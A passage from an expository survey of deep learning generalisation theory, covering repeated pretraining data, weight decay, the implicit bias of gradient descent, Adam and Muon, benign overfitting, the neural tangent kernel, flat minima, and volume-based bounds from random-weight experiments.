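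*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that almost the same ratio, rN/U, predicts the harm from repetition across its models. On average, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for web text. So larger models need fewer passes only when the amount of text stays the same.

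They also show that a small gap can accompany worse performance. When a model was trained on each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, its losses on seen and unseen text were nearly equal. But its loss on unseen text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when it was trained on the whole collection in each pass.

### What regularisation changes

The harm from repetition depends heavily on weight decay, which Chai and Xiong did not use. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant P by about 70%. The number of weights per token was the same in both cases, so the number of weights can't fully explain overfitting here either.

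Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even when each had its best number of passes. They then tuned weight decay, step size and the number of passes together for each model. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the loss now fell steadily with size. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered it further:

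| Method | Lowest loss per token | Data the usual method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations from curves fitted to only four model sizes. Among the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, the best single one matched 2.09 times as much data, and an average of five matched 3.75 times as much. An unlimited model is also impractical, but they trained a single model with 300 million weights to imitate an average of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

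Regularisation mattered far less when Inception was trained with repeated passes over CIFAR-10. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) confirms that regularisation is important when text is repeated, and reports a further improvement from training models to predict the next token with some of the input hidden. The benefit depends on repetition. When Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens each time it appeared, the loss rose by 0.021 bits per byte in a single pass but fell by 0.154 over sixteen.

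Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, often makes several passes over a small dataset. From the second pass on, the training loss no longer estimates the loss on new examples, and the gap between them returns. Repetition can still help. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With smaller batches and repeated passes, its average score on three mathematics tests was 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for the standard method. Averaging eight such models raised the score to 40.6%, slightly above that of a single model trained by the standard method on 73 billion tokens. Weight decay did not help here.

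## Implicit bias: which of many solutions gradient descent picks

After the first pass through the data, a convergence proof shows only that the training loss falls. An overparameterised model usually has infinitely many weight settings with zero training loss. Only some of these generalise, so whether the trained model does depends on which one the algorithm reaches. Learning theorists call the algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias.

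### The smallest solution of a least-squares problem

The simplest case is a linear model with the squared loss, (1/2n) · Σ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)². The gradient is

(1/n) · Σ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

which is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If gradient descent starts from zero, the weights therefore remain a combination of the inputs at every step.

Suppose it converges to weights w that fit the data exactly, and let v be any other exact solution. Both give the same outputs on the training data, so v − w is perpendicular to every input. It is then also perpendicular to w, because w is a combination of inputs, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

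‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

So w is shorter than every other exact solution, although nothing in the loss rewards small weights.

Gradient descent on the squared error of a single equation, 3a + 4b = 1, reaches the solution nearest its starting point. The gradient is always a multiple of (3, 4), so descent from zero moves in that direction and stops at (0.12, 0.16), which has norm 0.2. The weights (3, −2) also fit exactly, but their norm is about 3.6. From (1, 1), descent stops at (0.28, 0.04). According to Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, neither momentum nor the randomness of SGD changes this bias for least squares.

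Writing the same model with different weights does change which solution gradient descent picks. If we set a = p² and b = q² and run gradient descent on p and q in very small steps, starting both at 0.001, the result is a ≈ 0.011 and b ≈ 0.242. The derivative for q is proportional to 4q and the derivative for p is proportional to 3p, so q grows faster and almost fits the equation by itself before p becomes large. As the starting values shrink, the result tends to (0, 0.25), the solution with the smallest *sum* of absolute values.

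Deep networks also multiply weights together, since each layer acts on the output of the one before. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture about the simplest such case, a model that is the product of two matrices. According to the conjecture, gradient descent with infinitesimally small starting weights and steps finds the product with the smallest sum of singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions). Minimising this sum favours matrices of low rank.

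### When fitting noise does little harm

The minimum-norm solution of a linear regression can predict well even when it fits the noise in the labels. Peter Bartlett and three co-authors worked out in 2020 when this happens, and called it benign overfitting.

Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in p others, each with a small variance λ. Call an input's component in those p directions its weak part. If p is much larger than the number of training examples n, the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about pλ. The model can then fit a label error eᵢ by adding eᵢ/(pλ) times the weak part of xᵢ to its weights, which hardly changes its predictions on the other training examples.

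On a new input x, these additions change the prediction by Σ eᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩/(pλ), where the inner products involve only the weak parts. Each inner product has variance pλ². If the label errors have variance σ², the total has variance nσ² · pλ²/(pλ)², or σ²n/p. The strong directions add about σ²k/n, as in an ordinary regression with k weights, so fitting the noise adds about

σ² · ( k/n + n/p )

to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million weak ones, that is only 1.1% of the noise variance. The general theorem allows weak directions of unequal variance and replaces p by an effective number of them, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ².

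The total variance of the weak directions, pλ, must also be small compared with n, or they absorb the signal too. If the strong directions have variance 1 and λ is 0.00001, then pλ is 10 and the signal shrinks by about 1%. The memorised noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example was harmless for a similar reason.

Benign overfitting therefore depends on the data as well as the algorithm. An input with one or two coordinates does not have many weak directions in which to store the errors. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that ReLU networks that interpolate noisy regression data overfit, with effects ranging from moderate to catastrophic.

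### The maximum margin in classification

The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)) with u = y⟨w, x⟩, never reaches zero. If some boundary separates the classes, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by making the weights larger, and there is no final w. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w, however, and Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction tends to that of the maximum-margin separator. After t steps,

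w(t) = ŵ · ln t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y⟨ŵ, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, unlike the least-squares result.

This happens because each example's contribution to the loss gradient is proportional to e^(−u) once its score u is large. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first contributes e² ≈ 7 times as much. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24 and the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and w becomes a positive combination of them, with signs given by their labels. The maximum-margin separator is the only separator with this property.

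The same exponential makes the margin converge slowly. Along ŵ, the score u of the closest examples grows at a rate proportional to e^(−u), and the solution of du/dt = e^(−u) is u ≈ ln t. The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving that gap means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Coming within ε of the maximum takes about e^(c/ε) steps, for some constant c.

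This matters because, in the earlier linear example, a classifier with 94% of the maximum margin did no better than guessing. If the relative shortfall were exactly 1/ln t, reaching 99% of the maximum would take e¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁴³. A variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient as the loss shrinks converges much faster, with a shortfall of order (ln t)/√t for the exponential loss.

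Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 long after it had fitted the data:

| Passes through the data | Training error | Validation error | Training loss | Validation loss | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.03 | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.02 | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 20.3 |
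| 2,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 27.5 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory predicts this for linear models, because larger weights make the model more confident on every example, including those it gets wrong. Stopping at the lowest validation loss in the table would have kept the network with 12.4% error. But most of the improvement in validation error came before the training error reached zero. The last 3,600 passes lowered the validation error by only 0.2 points, so slow growth of the margin explains little of this network's accuracy.

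### Several layers, and what remains unproved

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous networks in 2020. In such a network, the margin that matters is the lowest value of yᵢf(xᵢ; w/‖w‖) over the training examples, with all the weights together scaled to length 1. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, summarise what theorists know about gradient descent here. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved, also in 2020, that the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li proved that any limit is a stationary point of the problem

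minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; w) ≥ 1 for every i

At a stationary point, w is a non-negative combination of the gradients of yᵢ f(xᵢ; w) at the examples with the smallest margin, so no small change to w can increase the margin to first order. This guarantees that the margin is the largest possible for a linear model, but not for a network.

A small homogeneous model shows how gradient descent can miss the maximum margin. Let f = 3p² + 4q², with one training example whose label is +1. If the weights have length 1, the margin reaches its maximum of 4 at p = 0. The point q = 0 is also stationary, but its margin is only 3. If q starts at exactly zero, its derivative is zero and it never moves, so gradient descent ends with the smaller margin. Gradient descent escapes from any other starting value of q. In a ReLU network, a similar problem is harder to escape. A unit that outputs zero on every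 training example receives no gradient, so training never brings it into use, even if it could have enlarged the margin.

The margin at a stationary point could be well below the maximum, so reaching one doesn't imply any bound on the error. Many modern networks also aren't homogeneous, because they have constant terms or connections that skip layers, although later work covers some of these networks.

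### Adam, Muon and other margins

Engineers usually train language models with Adam or, more recently, Muon instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by that gradient's recent typical size, so all the weights move by roughly equal amounts. This changes the solution, even for 3a + 4b = 1 with a start at zero and small steps:

| Method | Measure of size that it minimises | Solution | Output for the new input (5, −4) |
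|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Length | (0.12, 0.16) | −0.04 |
| Changing only the weight with the largest gradient | Sum of absolute values | (0, 0.25) | −1 |
| Equal steps for all weights, roughly as in Adam | Largest absolute value | (0.143, 0.143) | +0.14 |

AdaBoost belongs in the second row because each round changes the vote of one base classifier. With small enough steps, it finds the largest margin relative to the sum of the votes.

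Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but whose non-zero singular values are all 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that, for linear models, this update maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

Gronich and Vardi extended these results to homogeneous networks with smooth activations, such as the square of ReLU. They proved that Adam tends to a stationary point of the margin maximisation problem in which the size of the weights is measured by the largest absolute weight. Muon does the same when size is measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer. Both proofs assume that the step size shrinks over time and that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. In a test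 on 2,048 MNIST digits, gradient descent, Adam-like methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin by their own measure, with both ordinary ReLU and its square.

Muon as implemented in practice may have a different bias in the long run. Computing exact singular values is slow, so the usual implementation divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that on separable linear problems with suitably small steps, this version finds the same separator as gradient descent. As the training loss tends to zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, and the division no longer scales it to a length of about 1. The polynomial then multiplies every singular value by about the same factor, 3.44⁵ or roughly 480, so the update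 is a multiple of the gradient.

For a single example whose input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, exact Muon gives the two diagonal weights a ratio of 1 and gradient descent gives them a ratio of 2. When Wu and colleagues ran practical Muon for 500,000 updates, its ratio approached 2. With ε set to zero, the theory instead gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximises neither exact Muon's margin nor gradient descent's. They also proved that a suitable version of practical Muon maximises the same margin as exact Muon if it applies its polynomial more and more often as training goes on.

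Gradients become as small as 10⁻⁷ only after a model has fitted its data almost perfectly. Gronich and Vardi leave out the corresponding constant in Adam because it is negligible throughout a typical run. So both theorems can be correct but describe different stages of training.

None of these results predicts which optimiser will give the lower test error. The input (5, −4) in the table gets a positive score from one solution and negative scores from the others, and the correct sign depends on the source of the data. Both 2026 papers concentrate on margins, and Gronich and Vardi leave open when deliberately choosing an optimiser would improve generalisation. The theorems also concern the limit of zero training loss. A language model trained in one pass over its text never approaches that limit, so the theorems do little to explain why Adam or Muon works well in pretraining.

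### Very wide networks as linear models

Another line of theory describes the beginning of training. Consider a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aⱼ · max(⟨wⱼ, x⟩, 0)

where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 and only the vectors wⱼ change. Moving one wⱼ by a distance of 1/√m changes the output by at most about 1/m, for inputs of length 1. If all m units move by this much in helpful directions, the output can change by about 1. In a network with a million units, each vector therefore needs to move by only about a thousandth, and very few units switch on or off for a given input.

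The network then stays close to its tangent at the starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩

This is a linear model in w − w₀, with the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) in place of the input. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Johannsen (2026) explains it plainly in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

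With the squared loss, everything proved for least squares now applies. Let K be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and r the vector of errors on the training data. Each step of gradient descent multiplies r by I − ηK/n, where I is the identity matrix. If all the eigenvalues of K are positive and the step size is small enough, the errors tend to zero for any labels, including random ones. Among all exact solutions of the linear model, descent finds the one closest to w₀, at a squared distance of

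r₀ᵀ K⁻¹ r₀

where r₀ is the vector of errors at the start. This distance can pass the test of telling true labels from random ones. Errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues disappear quickly and cost little movement. Random labels are spread over all the eigenvectors, so the network takes longer to fit them and has to move further. True labels cost less if they lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors.

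However, the approximation excludes feature learning. Training a linear model only reweights fixed features, while real networks develop new features in their hidden layers. The networks that trained on random labels and then did better on fresh images could not have learned useful features in this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such theorems may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining what they learn.

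Fixed features can also require more data. Qiao and colleagues consider functions of one variable whose slope changes by a limited total amount. The best methods achieve a squared error of order n^(−4/5), but any kernel method, including this one, has a worst-case error of order n^(−2/3). Cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data at the first rate and 32 times at the second. Telgarsky observes that theorists understand the solutions of gradient descent only very close to the start of training and very late in it, and that practice seems to lie in between.

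### How the step size limits sharpness

Flat minima offer a way to study that middle stage. Measure sharpness by the largest curvature λ of the training loss in any direction. Near a minimum, the loss in that direction is about λw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum, and one step of gradient descent gives

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w

If λ is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before. With η = 0.01, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 200. At a sharpness of 250, the distance from the minimum would grow by half at every step.

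Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on the full dataset reach this limit. Sharpness rises during training until it is close to 2/η and then hovers there, a state they called the edge of stability. (This is stability of the training process, not algorithmic stability.) Larger steps therefore lead to flatter solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a simplified model in which theorists can derive both the rise and the levelling off. It adds that the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, which helps SGD escape sharp minima better than uniform noise would.

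Whether flatter solutions generalise better is a separate question. In Johannsen's experiments, the solutions found with large batches were 11.8 times as sharp as those found with small batches, and generalised worse by 1.61 percentage points. Batch size also changes other things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that a network's sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same. The model f(x) = abx, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with half the squared error, fits exactly whenever ab = 1, and its sharpness is then a² + b². The weights (1, 1) have a sharpness of 2 and the weights (10, 0.1) a sharpness of 100.01, but they define the same function. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers, so a network that generalises well can always be made arbitrarily sharp without changing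 its function.

Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, a² + b² is never below 2 when ab = 1. So sharp solutions can generalise, but the objection doesn't rule out that flat solutions always do.

### When flatness limits overfitting

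Qiao and colleagues proved that they do in one simple setting, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input variable and the squared loss. The graph of such a network is a chain of straight pieces. If the step size is η and the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

Σ |change of slope at x| · g(x) ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max · √(2 · training loss)

The sum runs over the kinks in the graph, x_max is the largest absolute value of any input (or 1 if that is larger), and the training loss is half the mean squared error. The weight g(x) is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges. With η = 0.1 and zero training loss, the weighted changes of slope add up to at most 9.5, however many units the network has.

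The proof splits the curvature into two parts. One comes from the gradients of the network's output, and its largest value is at least 1 plus twice the sum above. The other comes from the training errors and can cancel at most 2x_max√(2 · training loss) of the first. Since the total curvature is at most 2/η, rearranging gives the bound.

A network that fits noisy labels exactly cannot meet this condition. If n points are evenly spaced over an interval of length 2, neighbours are about 2/n apart, so label noise of size σ forces slopes of order σn. The slope changes at most of the points, so the changes add up to order σn². Gradient descent can therefore settle on an interpolating network only if its step size is of order 1/n² or less. Away from the edges of the data, the generalisation gap of a flat solution is at most of order n^(−2/5). If the solution also fits the training data at least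 as well as the true function does, its squared distance from that function falls at the optimal rate of n^(−4/5). Nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches such a solution, although it did in experiments.

The result depends on the squared loss. For the logistic loss, Qiao and Wang constructed networks that fit *any* labels with a score of γ on every training point and a sharpness of at most order

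(n²γ + 1) · e^(−γ)

For n = 100 and γ = 20, this is about 0.0004. The logistic loss, which most classifiers use, becomes flat wherever the model is confident, whether or not the label is noise, so flatness alone is not enough to distinguish true labels from random ones. Qiao and Wang recover a guarantee if the weights stay bounded, or in the region where the model is still uncertain, under further assumptions.

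More input dimensions weaken the guarantee even for the squared loss. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, the generalisation gap of flat solutions still tends to zero as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as much in 100.

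This happens because a flat cut near the surface of a high-dimensional ball can separate a few points from all the rest. A hidden unit that is active only on those points can have very large weights without adding much to the average curvature. In one of their experiments, training with large steps produced many such units and a squared error of about 1.1, while training with weight decay gave 0.055. Networks with small weights don't need exponentially more data as the dimension grows, so explicit regularisation can avoid that requirement here, while the implicit bias towards flatness cannot.

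Real data usually occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the inputs lie in a union of m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the number of coordinates. For m = 10 and n = 50,000 examples, this is 0.64 before constants, so the theorem gives the right trend but the bound is too loose to be useful numerically.

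If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, flatness does nothing to prevent overfitting, because a single hyperplane can separate any one point from the rest. A network can then fit every label exactly and remain below the edge of stability. High-dimensional random noise lies very close to such a sphere. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why networks overfit random noise more easily than real images, as Zhang and colleagues observed in 2016.

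## Whether networks generalise without help from the optimiser

The theorems about margins and flatness start from the updates that gradient descent makes. We can test how much those updates matter by finding weights that fit the training data without using gradient descent. If the resulting networks generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture and the data explain the generalisation. If they do worse, the difference is the optimiser's contribution.

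### Training without sampling noise

A mild version of this test keeps gradient descent and removes only the noise that comes from small batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient on all 50,000 images. With settings tuned for SGD, this lowered the accuracy from 95.70% to 75.42%. But 300 passes through the data give SGD 117,000 updates and full-batch descent only 300, so they adapted the training step by step:

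| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty in the last row imitates a known side effect of SGD. With a moderate step size η, SGD behaves roughly like gradient descent on the training loss plus

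(η/4) · average over batches of ‖gradient on the batch‖²

This average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the spread of the batch gradients around it. SGD therefore favours weights at which the batch gradients are similar. Geiping and colleagues added this term to the loss, using fixed blocks of 32 images. Adding a similar term to SGD itself hardly changed its accuracy, as we would expect if SGD already favours such weights.

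Longer training and the cap recovered 18 of the original 20 points, so most of the difference was a problem of optimisation. The penalty and larger steps added few points, but they removed about 30% of the remaining errors. The noise from random crops and flips did not matter either. When ten fixed altered copies of each image replaced them, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

Networks can generalise without any randomness in the updates. But full-batch training still follows the gradient, and the best version needed a penalty that imitates an effect of SGD. The experiment shows that we can replace one part of the optimiser's bias, but not whether networks need such a bias at all.

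*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a convolutional network trained with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. Every version generalised far better than a linear model, though some optimisers did better than others.

### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) fitted networks without using gradients. They drew all of a network's weights at random, checked whether it classified every training image correctly, and drew again if it did not. Random guessing between two classes labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each additional image doubles the number of attempts needed. They therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

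The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of these weights fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data does not guarantee good test accuracy. Yet the networks found by guessing weights reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the data, so even a blind search usually finds one.

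Chiang, Ni and colleagues explained in a talk on the work that they compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. Without this grouping, SGD did much better, because most guessed networks fit the data with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with how Chiang and colleagues had started SGD. The initial weights, spread evenly between −1 and 1, were unusually large. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network gets every image right. The gradients then almost vanish, so SGD makes little further progress while the margins are still small.

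Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guessed networks that fitted the data averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. The smaller weights didn't help guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. When they started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them. In this experiment, then, the networks that generalise best are a small part of those that fit the data, but SGD still reaches them.

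### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, reasoning that an effect seen with both SGD and guessing must come from the architecture. They used LeNet, fully connected networks and small ResNets on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and ships.

Wider networks did better with SGD, but with guessing their accuracy stayed about the same, as did the chance that a random network fits the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which also found larger margins in wider networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessing too, but they grouped networks by a loss that depends on the chosen measure of weight size. With a different measure, Peleg and Hein got the opposite trend within each group, so they relied on plain test accuracy.

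Adding layers, by contrast, made guessed networks worse, and made networks trained with SGD worse or left them unchanged. Deeper random networks also fitted the data less often. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 images and deep networks do very well with more data.

### Why a random network that fits may be simple

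Guessing is less accurate than well-tuned SGD, but its 82.8% accuracy is still far above the 50% expected by chance. Something other than the optimiser must account for that improvement over chance.

One reason is that different weights often compute the same function, and more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. An example is a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = a · max(bx, 0), in which a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, five include a zero and give the function that is zero everywhere. The other four each give a different function. A random choice of weights is therefore five times as likely to produce the zero function as any one of the others.

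Larger networks show the same tendency. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes work by Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) in which the probability that a random network computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. When Mingard and colleagues changed the networks to weaken this preference for simple functions, the networks generalised less well.

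In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues turned the idea into a generalisation bound for networks whose weights take only a limited number of values. Let p be the probability that random weights compute exactly the correct function. Weights that do so fit any training sample, while weights with a risk above ε fit n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn), as in the zero-error bound.

On average over training samples, then, bad settings that happen to fit make up at most a share e^(−εn) of all settings, while correct ones always make up p. A random network that fits the data therefore has a risk above ε with probability at most e^(−εn)/p. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

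risk ≤ ( ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

Pakman and colleagues compare this with the bound for a finite class. Blind search needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, so the class in effect has only 1/p models.

It remains to show that p is not too small. Suppose that a small network, with w units per layer, computes the correct function, and that we draw random weights for a network with W units in each of D layers. In every layer, w of the W units can copy the small network, provided that the connections to them from the other units are zero. (If the small network has fewer layers, the remaining layers pass its output along.) This fixes about wW weights per layer and leaves all the others free. If each weight has q possible values, including those the copy needs, p is at least about q^(−wWD), and the bound becomes

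risk ≲ wWD · ln q / n

Counting every weight would give W²D · ln q / n, which is larger by a factor of W/w. For w = 10, W = 100, D = 5 and q = 16, the large network has about 50,000 weights, and the copy fixes 5,000 of them. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the risk is about 28%, while counting every weight gives a vacuous 277%.

The proof does not rely on an optimiser, but it assumes that some small network computes the correct function. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the preference for simple functions as more basic than the volume hypothesis. Whether a set of weights generalises depends on the source of the data, and a preference for simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple.

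### What happens with more data

The bound also suggests that SGD's advantage should shrink as the training set grows, because each new example rules out more of the bad settings. Guessing cannot test this, because with ten classes and 600 images, random labels would all be right only once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts.

Pakman and colleagues instead estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics.

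1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new training and test accuracies.
2. If the current estimate is that fewer settings have the new combination, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with probability equal to the old combination's estimated count divided by the new one's.
3. Multiply the estimated count for the resulting combination by a factor above 1, which makes the algorithm less likely to return there.
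4. Once the algorithm has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

The walk therefore reaches weight settings that random guessing would never find. Pakman and colleagues ran it on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The number of settings that fitted every training image peaked sharply at one level of test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from those settings would almost certainly score close to that level. Gradient training's advantage over this level generally shrank as the training set grew.

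They suggest that this resolves a contradiction in earlier work. Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD using at most 32 images. Other researchers had estimated volumes with much more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often did at least as well as those trained with SGD. The explanation is plausible, but 600 images are still few, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

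In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured volumes around trained solutions and found that some sharp minima generalise well but take up so little of parameter space that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, these sharp minima become larger relative to the others. This would help explain why flat solutions often generalise better even though flatness is not necessary.

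### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting proof fails for ordinary networks, because a randomly drawn real number is never exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the proof to ReLU networks with real weights between −M and M. In this version, a network fits the data if every output is within τ of its training label, and its risk is the probability that its output for a new input is off by more than τ.

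Their proof again places a small network inside the large one, but makes the surplus units output zero. Each surplus unit gets a bias close to −M and only tiny weights from the units that copy the small network, so its input is negative and the ReLU returns zero. The weights on connections that leave the surplus units can then take any value. The copied weights may vary within short intervals around their original values. The construction again restricts about wW weights per layer, but to intervals instead of single points, so the set of suitable weights has positive volume.

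These intervals have to be short, because a small error in one layer can grow in each later layer of the small network. If that network has d layers, the necessary length can shrink exponentially with d, which adds a factor of d to the logarithm of the volume. Apart from other logarithms and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, the risk of a random fitting network is then at most of order

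wdWD / n

Small networks that tolerate errors well can give a better rate. The result holds for every small network that explains the data, so the best one determines the guarantee, even if nobody knows which one it is.

The logarithms matter a good deal in practice. Take w = 10, d = 3, D = 5 and τ = 0.01, with ten inputs and all inputs and weights between −1 and 1. For W = 100, the theorem's bound is about 344,000/n, leaving out the constant. The theorem therefore needs hundreds of thousands of examples, but the network has about 42,000 weights, so it would no longer be overparameterised. For W = 10,000, the bound is about 34 million/n and the network has about 400 million weights, so the theorem can guarantee something about a network with more weights than examples.

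Madhow and Wang also allow m of the training labels to be wrong. No small network that computes the correct function can fit those labels, so the proof adds units that produce a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled input and zero at the other training inputs. Four ReLU units are enough for one spike. Spread over D layers, the spikes need roughly 4m/D extra units per layer, and the bound becomes, again without logarithms,

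W(wD + m)d / n

The proof uses such spikes only to show that enough weight settings fit the data, and the random network need not contain any. The theorem measures risk against the correct function, not the noisy labels, so it covers some cases of harmless overfitting. The bound can tend to zero if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than n. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, however, the bound is at least of order W times that share, which is already 100% for a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels.

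Both versions of the bound increase in proportion to the width W. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider guessed networks did no worse, and wider networks trained with SGD did better. So the bound is too pessimistic for random networks and does not account for the benefit of width under SGD. Madhow and Wang cite a 2025 result on matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, in which gradient methods can do better than random sampling. They describe their random learner as unrealistic and study it to isolate the effect of the architecture.

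### The probability of fitting the training set

All these proofs assume that a small network explains the data, and nobody knows how small such a network could be for real photographs. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis avoided this assumption in 2020 with the marginal-likelihood bound, which replaces p with P(S), the probability that random weights fit the actual training sample S.

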